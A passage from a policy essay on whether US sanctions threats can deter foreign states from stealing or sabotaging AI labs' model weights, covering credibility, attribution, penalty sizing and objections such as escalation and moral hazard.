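Foreign states probably expect little punishment, since the Treasury's sanctions over Chinese spying have fallen mostly on small contractors. Gekker and colleagues argue that adversaries may consider the risk of attacking acceptable because the United States has never said what it would do. A declared threat would correct that. But if foreign agencies have judged the risk by what the United States has done, they will want to see it act differently before they believe the threat.

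Getting adversaries to believe the threat is a bigger problem. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises the economist Thomas Schelling's conditions for deterrence. The threat must be clear, credible and aimed at something the adversary values, and the adversary must expect to escape punishment if it complies.

The best precedent for such a threat working is from 2015, when Xi made his promise on commercial espionage shortly after the US threatened sanctions. Nguyen likewise argues that sanctions deter when they are threatened rather than after they are imposed. Recent threats have been less convincing. More than four months after the Treasury secretary's warning, the US had apparently sanctioned no Chinese AI companies for distillation, and the administration had reportedly held off sanctioning the MSS to protect a trade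 truce. Friedman adds that CISA lost nearly a third of its staff in 2025. He also cites reports, which the Pentagon denied, that the defence secretary ordered Cyber Command to stop offensive operations against Russia.

The United States has also done little to reassure companies that comply. Its November rule on overseas computing power applies to Chinese companies whether or not they have distilled an American model. A company that expects to lose access to chips anyway loses nothing more by distilling an American model.

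Identifying the culprit has taken from 25 days after the Sony attack to almost eight months after NotPetya. That is fast enough for most purposes, since a late punishment can still deter an attacker who is fairly sure it will come. Noticing the theft is harder, and a lab that does not know its weights have been stolen will not report it to the FBI.

Attackers who use AI may take longer to identify. Lee describes an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 in which up to eight AI agents, working almost without human help, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli company that investigated, could not tell which AI model the attackers used. Chinese developers also don't publish reports on criminal misuse of their models, so investigators lack a source of evidence that American developers provide. Still, investigators can sometimes trace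 hackers through their servers or their employer without knowing which model they used.

The premise about penalties and gains is the weakest, because nobody can make a thief give up stolen weights. Investigators can sometimes freeze stolen cryptocurrency before the thieves spend it, but a foreign state can keep hidden copies of a file. It could also publish the weights. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they are published.

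Deterring theft takes a larger penalty when the thief can keep what it stole. Suppose a stolen asset is worth $1 billion to a state that sees a one-in-four chance of being caught and punished. If it would have to return the asset when caught, its expected gain is $750 million, so a penalty of more than $3 billion should deter it. If it could keep the asset, it would gain the full $1 billion either way, and the penalty would have to exceed $4 billion. If the chance of being caught were one in two, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion for an asset it had to return and $2 billion for one it could keep. Sanctions on a contractor in Sichuan are a far smaller penalty than any of these.

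Some punishments could still reduce the gain from a theft after it happens. A company that built products on stolen weights would need chips, customers and banks for as long as it sold those products, and the United States can restrict its access to all three. A declared threat might therefore work better against the company that receives the weights than against the spies who steal them. It would do much less to deter an army that kept the weights for itself. If a government believed that the model could decide a war, sanctions probably wouldn't change its mind.

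### The objections

A public statement might reveal to foreign governments which targets are valuable and poorly defended. Gekker and colleagues raise this objection themselves and advise careful wording. The risk seems small because American intelligence agencies said in 2024 that AI was already a priority target for foreign spies, and newspapers have since reported how weak the labs' security is.

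A more serious worry is escalation, since China could answer sanctions by limiting rare earth exports or charging American spies who do the same work. The usual reply is to begin with milder measures, and Just Security has proposed phased penalties for distillation. Phased penalties make sense for repeated conduct like distillation, because a company can stop when they start to hurt. They are poorly suited to weight theft, since the thief may need to succeed only once. Threats may also fail to deter sabotage, because a rival that attacks a lab out of fear of superintelligence may fear sanctions much less.

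A government may also fail to carry out its threat, which teaches foreign agencies to discount the next one. Just Security calls America's record on Chinese theft of intellectual property "a fair warning" but defends leaving sanctions to the president's discretion, so that he could postpone them or offer to drop them if a company stopped. The same discretion would let him do nothing, as he has done so far about distillation. The secret plan looks more useful here than the public statement, because officials who had already agreed on a response could act within days of a theft, whether or not anyone had believed the warning.

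The last objection is that a government promise to punish attackers would weaken the labs' incentive to protect themselves. Economists call it moral hazard when people take more risks because someone else bears the loss. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that protection against the most capable states could take five years of research and a massive investment. A lab might prefer to rely on the government's threat instead of paying for that protection.

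Punishing a foreign state would not compensate a lab, just as it did not compensate Sony, and the lab would still have lost its most valuable secret to a competitor. Even without a government promise, labs have too little incentive to protect their weights, because a lab that loses them bears only part of the harm. Much of the rest falls on the country, and no company will spend enough to prevent losses that others suffer. War on the Rocks reports the opposing view that companies already have strong reasons to be careful, but notes that secure data centres take years to build while the models improve in months.

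Direct help with security would probably create more moral hazard than a threat of sanctions, because it would pay for protection the labs might otherwise buy themselves, but it would also do more to stop a theft. The think tank IFP has proposed a national sprint to protect AI systems against the most capable states, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) likewise treats the labs' security as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision. A government that accepted that responsibility could make its help conditional on the labs' own spending. Gekker and colleagues similarly say a deterrence strategy should define what companies must do as well as what the government will do for them.
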